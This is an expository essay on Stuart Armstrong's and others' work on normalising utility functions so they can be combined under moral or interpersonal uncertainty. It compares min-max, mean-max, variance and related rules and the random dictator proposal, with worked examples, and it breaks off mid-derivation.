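# Stuart Armstrong on normalising and combining utility functions

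## Why utility functions need a common scale, and five ways to give them one

Economists and decision theorists represent preferences with utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome so that an agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. Some problems call for several utility functions at once, as when a person is unsure which of two moral theories is right, or a committee has to act for people who want different things. An obvious approach is to add the functions together and maximise the sum, which is meaningful only if they share a scale. A normalisation is a rule that picks one scale for each function. Stuart Armstrong, whom the OECD's contributor page describes as a mathematician and philosopher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared such rules in a series of posts between 2017 and 2019. He did much of the work behind the posts with Owen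 Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

### Shifts and rescalings

Knowing that an agent prefers C to B and B to A is not enough to determine how it will choose between gambles. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If A has the value 0 and C the value 1, B must have the value 1/2. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If A has the value −40 and C the value 60, B has the value 10, and the agent makes exactly the same decisions. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it doesn't change the preferences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of transformation, and it doesn't change the temperature being measured.

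The unit is therefore arbitrary. For example, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that we cannot tell from Alice's and Bob's utility functions whether the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

Only half of this freedom causes trouble. Suppose an agent gives credence p to the utility function u and 1 − p to the utility function v, where credence is the agent's probability that a function is the right one to follow. The natural thing is to maximise

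w = p·u + (1 − p)·v.

Adding a constant c to u raises w by p·c everywhere, so the ranking of options doesn't change. Multiplying u by r instead gives a new sum that is not, in general, a rescaling of the old one, so it can rank the options differently. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* groups all the functions that represent the same preferences into one utility class. We can add two functions, but the sum of two classes is not defined. Geometrically, a class has a direction but no length until a normalisation supplies one.

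Armstrong's worked case, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), concerns population ethics. An agent gives 99% credence to average utilitarianism, on which the best world has the highest average wellbeing, and 1% to total utilitarianism, on which the best world has the largest sum. In an otherwise empty universe the agent can create either one person with 2 units of utility or a thousand people with 1 unit each. The naive expected values are

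one person: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2
a thousand people: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10.99.

The agent creates the thousand, even though this is the worse choice under the theory it considers almost certainly true. Any credence in total utilitarianism above about 0.1% would have led to the same choice.

Shifting a utility function doesn't change which world has the higher sum, but rescaling it can. With the same numbers, adding 500 to every value under total utilitarianism makes the two sums 7 and 15.99, which are still 8.99 apart. Dividing those values by a thousand instead makes the sums roughly 1.98 and 1.00, so the single person becomes the better choice. Neither change affects how total utilitarianism itself ranks the two worlds.

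Armstrong makes the problem worse by adding a third option, ten thousand people with a millionth of a unit each, and a third theory, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Although he gives this theory a credence of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent, the expected value of the third option is a number with about 2,900 digits, which far outweighs everything else.

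The first calculation did have a scale, since both theories gave the world with one person the value 2, but this scale doesn't look neutral, even if it seems a natural one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider this way of comparing the theories. If total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions nearly every decision that affects population will follow total utilitarianism, however little credence it has. If the theories agree instead about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, nearly every such decision will follow average utilitarianism. Both scales are consistent with the two theories, and the second doesn't look neutral either.

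Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between moral theories are never, or almost never, possible. A normalisation need not contradict them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three ways to interpret one: as a claim about how theories really compare, as a fair way to weigh them whatever the true comparison is, or as a way to make decisions when there is no true comparison. They do not commit to any of the three, and most of what follows makes sense under all of them.

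### One agent or several

The comparison is called intertheoretic when the functions belong to rival moral theories in one agent's mind, and interpersonal when they belong to different people. The formal problem is the same, but Armstrong began with the single agent because it is simpler. People who must reach an agreement can threaten each other, trade favours and bargain hard, all of which affects the result. Someone who can burn down a neighbour's barn without losing anything can use that threat to win concessions that have little to do with how much either of them wants anything. A single agent unsure about ethics has nobody else to bargain with, so extortion doesn't arise. Armstrong also assumed that the agent's credences stay fixed, so that it never meets evidence about which values are right.

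He then divided normalisations into two kinds. An individual normalisation rescales each utility function without looking at the other functions or at the credences. If û₁, û₂ and so on are the rescaled functions, the agent maximises

p₁·û₁ + p₂·û₂ + … + pₙ·ûₙ.

A collective normalisation has the same final step, but the scale of each function may depend on the other functions and on the credences. Collective normalisations can include methods from bargaining theory because a Pareto outcome, ties aside, maximises some weighted sum of the utility functions. An outcome is Pareto if no change could improve it for one function without making it worse for another.

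A small example shows how the bargaining methods work. Two people may divide £12, but the first can take at most £6, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each person's utility is the money they receive.

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains over the no-agreement point. Here it gives £6 to each. Doubling one person's utility function would double every product and change nothing, so the method needs no common unit at the start.
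- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most that he or she could have got. The maxima are £6 and £12, so the first person receives £4 and the second £8.
- The mutual worth solution takes as each person's unit the gap between a default point and the outcome that he or she would choose with full control, and then maximises the sum. If the default is no agreement, a pound is worth a sixth of a unit to the first person and a twelfth to the second, and the sum is highest at £6 each.

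Armstrong counts the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as collective. The mutual worth solution is individual only if each function's default point is set without regard to the others, and he thinks this would violate the spirit of the method.

Armstrong (2017) gives a symmetry argument for individual normalisation in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, using two functions over five strategies. After a suitable rescaling, both functions take the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, but they attach them to different strategies. The agent can then treat its situation as having one utility function with those five values and not knowing which strategy leads to which value. That is ordinary uncertainty about consequences, and the standard response is to maximise expected value. In the original terms, this means maximising the sum of the two rescaled functions, each weighted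 by the agent's credence in it. The argument works for credences of 49% and 51% as well as for an even split. Cotton-Barratt suspected in a comment that the argument assumed too little to support its conclusion, and that matching the labels differently would give different advice. Armstrong replied that the advice would be the same, and he seems to be right, since relabelling the strategies does not alter the sum. But the argument covers only functions whose values match after rescaling, and Armstrong himself pointed out that a method could behave like an individual normalisation in those cases and not in others.

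### The five rules

All five rules treat a utility function as a spread of values over the things the agent could do. Armstrong takes these to be policies, where a policy is a complete plan saying what the agent does in every situation it may meet. He chose policies because they are what an agent really controls. Write u(π) for the expected utility, according to u, of following policy π. Most of the rules also need a measure, that is, a weight q(π) for each policy, with the weights adding up to 1. If the policies are finite in number and there is no better idea, each gets the same weight. Three quantities then follow:

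mean: μ = Σ q(π)·u(π)
mean difference: δ = Σ Σ q(π)·q(π′)·|u(π) − u(π′)|
variance: σ² = Σ q(π)·u(π)² − μ².

The mean difference is the average gap in utility between two policies drawn at random. Armstrong leaves out any utility function that has the same value for every policy, since the agent cannot affect it and normalising it would require dividing by zero.

Each rule divides a utility function by one measure of its size. The choice of measure matters, as shown by an example with four equally weighted policies and two utility functions held with equal credence. For policies A, B, C and D, u has the values 12, 2, 2 and 0, and v has the values 0, 4, 0 and 4. C can never beat A, and D can never beat B, so only A and B need comparing. The last two columns give the sum of the two rescaled functions, without the common factor of one half.

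| Rule | Divide by | Divisor for u | Divisor for v | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | max − min | 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Mean-max | max − μ | 8 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Min-mean | μ − min | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Mean difference | δ | 4.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.44 |
| Variance | σ | 4.69 | 2 | 2.56 | 2.43 |

The first two rules recommend B and the other three recommend A. (Under the variance rule the divisor is σ and not σ², because doubling a function quadruples its variance. Equalising the standard deviation is the same rule.)

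Three of the five methods have a history outside Armstrong's circle. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed min-max for moral theories in 2000, and it is called the zero-one rule in work on interpersonal comparison. Min-mean and mean-max came up as objections to it. In 1970, Amartya Sen asked why the zero-one rule should be fairer than one that amounts to min-mean, and Andrew Sepielli later asked the same about mean-max. The rules that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord present as new include variance, mean difference, and a variant of mean difference that uses the average distance from the median option.

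In July 2019 Armstrong suggested interpreting most of the divisors as willingness to pay. On this reading, the divisor is the most that an agent with utility function u would pay, in units of u, to have one way of making decisions replaced by another.

The min-max rule measures how much an agent with utility function u would gain by taking control from a nemesis, an agent that maximises −u. In the example the gain is 12, the difference between the best and worst policies. Armstrong found the idea behind the rule dubious because he saw no clear reason why the worst case should matter, and he thought that giving it a role might let extortion back in. But he found that the rule did surprisingly well on formal tests.

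Mean-max measures how much an agent gains by replacing a randomly drawn policy with its own choice, which is 8 in the example. This rule appealed to Armstrong most. He argued that the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best, and mean-max measures the distance between the two. His *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* adds that an agent that knew nothing about its utility function would gain the same amount by discovering it, since without that knowledge it could only act at random. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he still liked the intuition that each function gets an equal chance to move the outcome away from random and towards outcomes it ranks higher, but he had begun to doubt that "a random policy" was well defined.

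For min-mean, the agent pays to have a random process take over from the nemesis. Armstrong saw nothing meaningful in the difference between these two cases, and he seems to have included the rule mostly for completeness. For the mean difference, someone draws two outcomes at random and the agent pays to move from the worse to the better; the divisor is the average payment. The mutual worth solution also fits the scheme, with the agent paying to move from the default to full control.

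Neither variance nor the Nash solution can be interpreted as the value of a single swap of one decision-maker for another. The value of a swap is proportional to the gap in utility, so a gap of 10 counts ten times as much as a gap of 1. Variance squares distances from the mean, so a distance of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a distance of 1. Armstrong said he did not fully understand what the variance rule meant. He credited Cotton-Barratt with most of the work on it, including a result that it resists strategic lying in some circumstances.

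Interpreting the rules in terms of price makes it easier to see what each one holds equal across utility functions. It gives no independent reason to hold that thing equal, because each agent pays in its own units, and the original problem was how to compare those units.

A commenter on the 2018 post proposed setting the value of one dollar to be the same for every theory, so that behaviour does not depend on remote possibilities such as the worst policy an agent could follow. Armstrong answered that the value of a dollar reflects only how a function behaves close to the present situation, and that two very similar functions could end up with very different weights. The commenter then noticed that the rule also fails for a theory with diminishing returns. Each dollar taken from such a theory raises the value of its next dollar, so the rule lowers the theory's weight. The theory then loses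 more dollars, until it has none. The commenter still thought the rule sane for learning someone's values, though not for moral uncertainty.

The order of publication differs slightly from the order in which the work was done. Cotton-Barratt's *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013) came first. By 27 April 2017, the date of the permutation argument, Armstrong could already point to a list of normalisations. He published his main account on 3 July 2018, calling it old work worth revealing. He judged that the project had in a certain sense failed, because no rule was clearly superior in every way. The price reading followed on 18 July 2019, and the post on the best method to date on 2 September. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord published their paper in the *Journal of Philosophy* on 26 February 2020. They thank Armstrong in the first footnote, but unlike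 Armstrong in 2018, they tentatively chose variance as the best rule.

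## Armstrong's tests and the random dictator rule

Armstrong compared the five rules by checking how each behaves when the options change in ways that don't seem to matter. All five fail two familiar requirements, as does nearly every other method of adding utility functions. The five rules differ, though, in which of four weaker tests they pass.

### What every rule fails

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that an agent's choice stay the same when options it would not have chosen are removed. In the four-policy example above, the rules disagreed about A and B, and none chose C or D. But if we delete C and D, u has the values 12 and 2, v has the values 0 and 4, and A and B tie under all five rules, so all five recommendations depended on C and D. They tie because, with only two options, each rule divides a function by either the gap between its two values or half that gap,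 and the two functions cancel out.

Armstrong gave up this requirement because it conflicts with symmetry. Suppose two people can have one of five outcomes, with the utilities (0, 3), (1.2, 2.6), (2, 2), (2.6, 1.2) and (3, 0). Swapping the two people gives the same list, so a symmetric rule picks (2, 2). Now remove the last two outcomes, halve the first person's utilities and subtract 2 from the second person's. The rescaling changes nobody's preferences, and the remaining outcomes become (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). This list is also symmetric, so the rule picks (0.6, 0.6), which was originally (1.2, 2.6). The choice changed even though we removed only outcomes that the rule had not picked. One reader concluded that if a rule judges options only by comparing them with each other, the rejected options are always relevant.

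Another commenter accepted the proof but would rather have given up Armstrong's symmetry axiom, which held that neither the labels of the policies nor the details of carrying them out should matter. The commenter replied that policies have internal structure, which arbitrary relabelling destroys. For example, if an agent learns whether it is raining before it acts, each policy is a pair of actions, one for rain and one for dry weather, and the policy's expected utility is a weighted sum of the values of the two. Shuffling the pairs at random can turn this utility function into one that no assignment of values to actual results could produce.

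Armstrong first asked what structure the commenter had in mind, then worked out a much narrower version of symmetry. It allows only "stable" permutations, which turn every utility function that could arise from values on actual histories into another such function. An agent with any real choice always has at least one stable permutation besides the one that leaves everything in place, but in some situations there is a policy that no stable permutation can exchange for another.

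The same commenter worried that someone could rig the comparison by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to one theory. Working with policies removes most of this danger, because an impossible outcome adds nothing to any policy's expected utility and a very unlikely one usually adds little. Armstrong defended min-max similarly in 2018, pointing out that its worst case is the expected result of the worst policy, not the worst possible outcome.

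The other shared failure is vulnerability to lying, which means that replacing a utility function with a different one sometimes leads to a choice that the original ranks higher. In the four-policy example, the variance rule picks A, which has value 0 under v. If someone with preferences v reports value 2 for both C and D, instead of 0 and 4, the standard deviation of the reported function is 1.41 rather than 2. Its scale therefore rises, and the rule picks B, which has value 4 under v. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that yields Pareto outcomes, individual or collective, can be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying unless it is dictatorial.

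All five rules share the good property that the combined utility function changes continuously with the credences, the values and the measure. The chosen policy can still change abruptly. If two utility functions rank two policies in opposite ways, the agent switches from one policy to the other as its credence in one of the functions passes a half.

### The tests that separate them

Since full independence was out of reach, Armstrong looked for weaker requirements:

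- Negation: u and −u get the same scale.
- Cloned options: adding an option that every function values exactly like an existing one makes no difference.
- Irrelevant distinctions, weak form: suppose the agent will observe one of two things before acting, and each plan available after one observation has a counterpart after the other that every function values equally. Ruling out one of the two observations then makes no difference.
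- Irrelevant distinctions, strong form: the same holds when the agent might also observe some third thing.

Armstrong's 2017 table gave these results:

| Test | Min-max | Mean-max | Min-mean | Mean difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cloned options | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Irrelevant distinctions, weak | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Irrelevant distinctions, strong | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

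Only min-max, which Armstrong called the dumbest of the five, passes every test. The negation results are easy to check with the values 12, 2, 2 and 0, for which the mean-max divisor was 8. Negating them makes the best value 0 and the mean −4, so the divisor is 4 and −u gets twice the scale of u. Negation doesn't change the range, the variance or the mean difference.

These tests concern how the options are described, not whether the resulting weights are fair to the theories, so a perfect score is weaker support for min-max than it appears in the table. They also ignore how much computation is needed to find the scale. A commenter on the 2018 post noted that listing every possible policy is often impractical, and that an adversary might exploit a method that depends on such a list. The commenter wanted a rule that an agent could apply by sampling policies, and thought some kind of variance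 normalisation was probably best.

### Cloned options

Armstrong's example of cloning has two functions, u₀ and u₁, held with equal credence. Over three options, u₀ has the values −1, 1 and 0, and u₁ has the values −1, 0 and 1. Armstrong had already observed that all the rules agree when two functions have the same values in a different order, and here options 2 and 3 tie.

Now add a fourth option that is a clone of the third. The values of u₀ become −1, 1, 0, 0 and those of u₁ become −1, 0, 1, 1. With equal weights on the four options, the rules give:

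| Rule | Divisor for u₀ | Divisor for u₁ | Sum for option 2 | Sum for option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean-max | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Min-mean | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Variance | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

Min-max still has a tie, because a clone can't change the best or the worst value. Mean-max now picks option 3, because the clone duplicates the best option under u₁. This raises the mean of u₁ towards its maximum, so the divisor shrinks and u₁ gets more weight. The other three rules pick option 2, because the clone also moves the mean of u₁ further from its minimum and spreads out the values of u₁.

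How serious this is depends on the measure over options. If the two clones split the third option's weight, giving weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the tie returns under every rule. Armstrong accepted that ignoring the cloning test is more reasonable when there is a measure. But someone then has to supply a measure that divides an option's weight among its clones, which a uniform measure doesn't do.

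### Irrelevant distinctions

Variance fails the strong test because a policy fixes what the agent will do in every world it might turn out to be in. Suppose there are two worlds, W₀ and W₁, each with probability 1/2, and the agent will learn which one it is in before acting. The function u depends only on what happens in W₀, and v only on what happens in W₁. Within its own world, each has variance 1 across the available actions. A policy π consists of an action a₀ for W₀ and an action a₁ for W₁, so

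u(π) = ½·u(a₀) and v(π) = ½·v(a₁).

Halving a quantity quarters its variance, so both functions have variance 1/4 across policies and get the same scale.

Now suppose that in W₁ the agent also sees the result of a coin flip that has no effect on anything else. There are then two versions of W₁, each with probability 1/4, and a policy needs an action for heads and an action for tails:

v(π) = ¼·v(a_heads) + ¼·v(a_tails).

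Under a uniform measure on policies, the two actions vary independently. The variance of v is therefore the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its probability, which is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. The variance of u remains 1/4. The standard deviation of v falls by a factor of √2, so its scale rises by the same factor, or about 41%. If the irrelevant detail has a hundred equally likely forms, the scale of v rises tenfold.

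This is because a random policy rarely does very well or very badly in every branch, so the results average out. The best policy still takes the best action in each branch, so its value doesn't change, and neither do the worst policy's value and the mean. Min-max, mean-max and min-mean therefore pass. In this small case no decision changes, because u and v never compete, but the extra weight could change a close decision in some third world where they do. Armstrong's proof sketch describes the combination of worlds as a probability mixture of their values. Variance would pass under that description, since mixing two identical distributions gives the same distribution. His conclusion is right for policies, because their expected utilities are weighted sums.

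Variance passes the weak test because the coin flip there splits the whole situation rather than just one part of it, so the variance of every function falls by the same factor and the relative scales stay the same. The mean difference fails even the weak test. For example, three options might have the values 0, 1 and 2 under u and 1, 0 and 0 under v. The mean differences are 8/9 and 4/9, so v gets twice the scale of u. After an irrelevant fair coin flip there are nine policies, the mean differences are 52/81 and 28/81, and v gets only 1.86 times the scale of u.

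Armstrong called the strong failure a big worry. An agent using variance or mean difference could not ignore details that every utility function it was considering treated as irrelevant, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected, or what colour of ink a proposal is written in.

### The random dictator rule

Mean-max passes both irrelevance tests and was the rule Armstrong liked most, but its baseline is a random policy, and by September 2019 he had several objections to that. If an agent takes one option by typing one character and another by typing two, random typing will produce the first more often, regardless of the options' value. Clones also change the baseline. If option A leads to twenty further choices and option B to none, it's unclear whether a random policy should take A half the time or twenty times out of twenty-one. Infinite sets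 of options cause further problems. Armstrong's most basic objection was that a random policy includes things that no function under consideration would ever recommend.

He proposed replacing the random policy with a random dictator, which draws one of the functions according to the agent's credences and then follows the best policy for that function. A commenter on the 2018 post had already suggested weighting policies in this way when computing a mean or a variance. If bᵢ is the best policy according to uᵢ, the value of the random dictator policy r is

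uᵢ(r) = p₁·uᵢ(b₁) + p₂·uᵢ(b₂) + … + pₙ·uᵢ(bₙ).

The rule then rescales each function and maximises the weighted sum:

ûᵢ = uᵢ / (uᵢ(bᵢ) − uᵢ(r))
maximise p₁·û₁ + p₂·û₂ + … + pₙ·ûₙ.

The rule needs no measure over options. Clones make no difference, and neither do irrelevant distinctions, since splitting a world doesn't change the value of any function's best policy. But the divisor for each function depends on the credences and on which policies are best for the other functions, so the normalisation is collective rather than individual.

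The new baseline is well defined only if each function has a single best policy or if ties make no difference to the other functions, though Armstrong considered it well defined. In the four-policy example, B and D are equally good under v. If the dictator for v follows B, the divisors are 5 for u and 2 for v, and A and B tie at 2.40. If it follows D, the divisor for u rises to 6, and B beats A by 2.33 to 2.00. A tiny change in v can make either B or D the unique best policy, and the divisor for u then jumps between 5 and 6. The rule is therefore not continuous, although Armstrong listed continuity among its good properties.

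This also lets agents manipulate the rule. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* noted that agents who could choose what to submit as their best policy might give up a little of their own utility to damage the others' positions. Someone with preferences v can do this without losing any utility by submitting D, which is worse than B only for u. The random dictator rule therefore doesn't prevent the extortion that Armstrong feared from min-max.

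The divisor is zero if the random dictator policy is already optimal for some function, which happens when every function's best policy is also a best policy for that one. Armstrong proposed satisfying that function first and letting the others choose among the remaining policies, of which there should be many. But if the best compromise between the other functions is even very slightly worse for that function, the agent must reject the compromise, however little credence that function has.

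Another commenter raised the problem from voting theory that a random dictator never picks an option that is everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied that the rule built on the random dictator can pick such an option. Suppose there are n functions with equal credence, and each gives the value 1 to its own favourite option, 1/2 to a shared second choice, and 0 to everything else. The random dictator policy has the value 1/n for each function, so every divisor is 1 − 1/n and the agent can compare the plain sums. These are 1 for any favourite and n/2 for the shared second choice, so the agent picks the compromise whenever n is greater than 2. Armstrong added that lying can affect the normalisation, although the random dictator itself is immune to it.

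### Double counting

Armstrong found a more awkward problem himself, which he called "the rich get richer". Suppose two functions disagree completely: u gives 1 to option X and 0 to option Y, and v gives 0 to X and 1 to Y. The agent's credences are 0.9 in u and 0.1 in v. The random dictator picks X nine times out of ten, so it has the value 0.9 under u and 0.1 under v. The calculation is then

u: divisor 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, effective weight 0.9/0.1 = 9
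v: divisor 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, effective weight 0.1/0.9 = 0.111.

The credences are 9 to 1, but the effective weights are 81 to 1 because credence counts twice, once in the baseline and again in the sum. This changes the choice when there is a compromise option, Z, with value 0.95 under u and 0.9 under v. With weights of 9 to 1, Z beats X by 9.45 to 9. With weights of 81 to 1, X beats Z by 81 to 77.85, so the agent gives up nearly all the value available under v to avoid a 5% loss under u.

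The same thing happens with ten equally likely functions if nine of them agree and the tenth is opposed. A commenter pointed out that adding duplicates has a similar effect. If two opposed functions start with equal weight, adding a copy of one and giving all three equal credence makes the ratio 4 to 1, while the credences alone would give 2 to 1.

Armstrong considered using the square root of each credence. With two opposed functions, this brings the ratio from 81 to 1 back to 9 to 1. But nine nearly identical functions with credence 0.1 each would still outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1, and if they became identical and counted as one function, the ratio would suddenly drop to 9 to 1. He saw that all the obvious repairs had discontinuities, either when two functions converge or when a credence approaches zero. He was not sure how much the double counting mattered.

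Measuring from the policy the agent finally follows would be worse. A commenter proposed this in 2018, expecting it to reduce the weight of theories that did well, but then noticed a sign error. When a theory does well, the gap between its best policy and the actual one is small, so dividing by the gap gives the theory more weight.

### Learning the size of the universe

Wei Dai asked Armstrong what happens when an agent sets its scales first and learns important facts later. The problem came from an older post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* Dai (2014) imagined a total utilitarian and an egoist who both think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or unimaginably more. They can both gain by agreeing that the utilitarian will give the egoist a million dollars if the universe turns out to be small, and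 the egoist will give the utilitarian a hundred thousand if it is large. Dai noticed that the same bargain could apply between rival theories in one person's mind. Someone who then learned that the universe was small would have to stop caring much about the far future.

Normalisation can have this effect without any bargaining. Suppose total utilitarianism has 1 unit at stake in a small universe and 10,000 in a large one, while a rival theory has the same amount at stake in both. The agent is 99% sure the universe is small, so the expected stake for total utilitarianism is about 101 units. The agent normalises each theory by dividing its utilities by its expected stake. Total utilitarianism then has a rescaled stake of about 0.01 in the small universe and 99 in the large one, compared with 1 for its rival in both. It gets almost none of the agent's effort if the universe turns out to be small,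 and almost all of it if the universe turns out to be large.

Armstrong suggested computing a separate divisor for each possible size. In the example, total utilitarianism would then have a stake of 1 in either universe. He immediately recognised that this gives the theory less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and that the result is no longer a rescaling of the original function. In Dai's bargain, a total utilitarian wants to give up a great deal in a small universe for a little more in a large one. With separate divisors the two stakes count equally, so an agent weighing both theories sees nothing to gain from the trade, even though it is better under each theory. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement, and said he would think more about it.

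## The case for equalising variance

The variance rule fails two of Armstrong's four tests, and the case in its favour came mainly from Owen Cotton-Barratt. His 2013 paper, *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences*, was about groups of people choosing together. He later described equalising variance as the most natural way to put preferences on one scale and add them. Armstrong credited him with the result that the rule resists lying. Suppose each voter submits a utility function, the group rescales them all to the same variance, and the option with the highest sum wins. A voter who doesn't know what the others will submit does best by reporting their real preferences. The result depends on that ignorance, and the lie that worked in the four-policy example required knowing u.

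### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply the variance rule to moral theories. They begin with the principle of equal say, which is that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They defend it by appeal to neutrality, arguing that a method for handling moral uncertainty should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to a theory someone is very confident in, whichever theory that is.

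In their example of how this can go wrong, a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has equal value under both views, as seems natural to assume, then a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person must not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

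One objection is that only people, not theories, can be treated unfairly. If Kantianism loses in the calculation, nobody suffers an injustice, and if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. The reply depends on which of the three interpretations of a normalisation we adopt. If a normalisation is a claim about how theories really compare, equal say may be irrelevant, and the three authors disagree about this. They think equal say clearly matters under the other two interpretations.

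A group might accept that one member, a "utility monster", really does have preferences strong enough to dominate every decision, and still scale down that member's utilities to be fair to the others. If no true comparison between people's utilities exists, a group can still use range voting, in which everyone scores the candidates on the same fixed scale, whether or not a ten means the same thing to each voter. The objection therefore still allows equal say as a way to weigh theories, but not as evidence about their real stakes.

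### Inversions, outliers and Sophie

The first cases compare a theory with its inversion. Suppose a theory gives nine options the value 1 and one option the value 0, so its inversion gives one option the value 1 and nine the value 0. Mean-max normalisation divides the first theory's values by 0.1 and the second's by 0.9, which gives the first nine times the scale of the second. Min-mean does the reverse. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both rules for this reason, unless someone can show why rare, extremely good options should count differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

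This is Armstrong's negation test, but he still preferred mean-max after it failed the test. He holds that an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. That view does distinguish the two theories, because a random choice already achieves 90% of the possible value under the first and only 10% under the second. It is less clear why the first theory, which has less to gain, should get the larger scale.

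The case against min-max concerns Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Min-max sets the gap between permitted and forbidden acts under the ban equal to the full range of utilitarian value, which is 20 billion lives if we treat a life of agony as the negative of a happy life. If four people are in danger, saving them is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that range, while breaking the ban is a loss equal to the full range. Weighted by Sophie's credences, the expected loss from lying is about fifty million times the expected gain. It would still be about fifty times the gain if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

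The ban gets so much power because min-max depends only on the two extreme values. An example with ten options and three theories shows the effect: a two-level theory (five options at 1, five at 0), an outlier theory (one at 1, one at 0, eight at 0.5) and a one-sided theory (nine at 1, one at 0). The two-level theory has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the outlier theory 0.22. The table gives each theory's scale relative to the two-level theory's.

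| Rule | Two-level | Outlier | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Deviation from the median | 1 | 5 | 5 |

All three alternatives to min-max increase the relative scale of the outlier theory, as the authors wanted. The authors found it unclear which of the three increases it by the right amount.

Sophie's case may be evidence against equalising variance. If the ban forbids half of all options, a lie loses two standard deviations on the ban's scale, and Sophie is permitted to lie to save four people only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value is below about 198 lives. If nearly all options are close to zero, options worth plus or minus ten billion lives push the standard deviation above this limit once their combined weight exceeds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Under the mean difference rule, the corresponding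 weight is about 10⁻⁸. Variance squares the distances, so a few extreme options can still remove most of utilitarianism's influence on ordinary decisions.

### Distance from indifference

Since intuitions about cases don't settle the choice, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two formal arguments. The first starts from the idea that a theory has no influence on decisions if it is indifferent between all options. They propose measuring a theory's influence by the distance from its utility function to the nearest indifferent one. Theories then have equal influence when their utility functions are equally far from indifference.

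With two options, A and B, we can plot a utility function as a point whose coordinates are the values of A and B. The indifferent functions form the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. To find the nearest point on that line, we replace both values by their mean:

(−4, 1): nearest point (−1.5, −1.5), distance √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54, standard deviation 2.5
(3, 4): nearest point (3.5, 3.5), distance √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, standard deviation 0.5

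Rescaling both functions to a standard deviation of 1 while keeping their means gives (−2.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 4.5), which are equally far from the diagonal. The same construction works for any finite number of options.

The paper's proof gives the distance as the standard deviation, but it is actually the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of options. For a fixed list of options this factor is the same for every theory, so the conclusion holds. The factor would matter if we averaged squared distances over decisions with different numbers of options, because decisions with more options would count for more.

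The choice of distance is a bigger problem. Take the function u from the four-policy example, with values 12, 2, 2 and 0:

- Ordinary Euclidean distance: the nearest constant is the mean, 4, and the distance is 9.38, or twice the standard deviation. Equalising it gives the variance rule.
- The sum of the absolute differences: the nearest constant is the median, 2, and the distance is 12. Equalising it gives the rule based on deviation from the median.
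- The largest single difference: the nearest constant is the midpoint, 6, and the distance is 6, or half the range. Equalising it gives min-max.

These belong to an infinite family of distances, and the authors concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously the correct one. In its favour, they point out that it alone in the family treats all directions in the space equally. Every distance in the family already treats the options alike. Euclidean distance is also unchanged when the space is rotated, but a rotation blends the values of different options in a way that has no obvious meaning for a decision. The argument does rule out mean-max and min-mean, because a function and its negative are always equally far from indifference.

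### The value of a little more credence

The second argument gives a reason for the squaring. It comes from the study of elections, where a person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result if all the ways others could vote are equally likely. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask what a theory gains when the agent's credence in it rises by a tiny amount.

Let S be the combined utility function the agent is using, and let T be the normalised function of some theory. Adding a small credence p in T changes S to (1 − p)·S + p·T. If S ranks B above A but T ranks A above B, the change reverses the order only when

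S(B) − S(A) < p/(1 − p) · (T(A) − T(B)).

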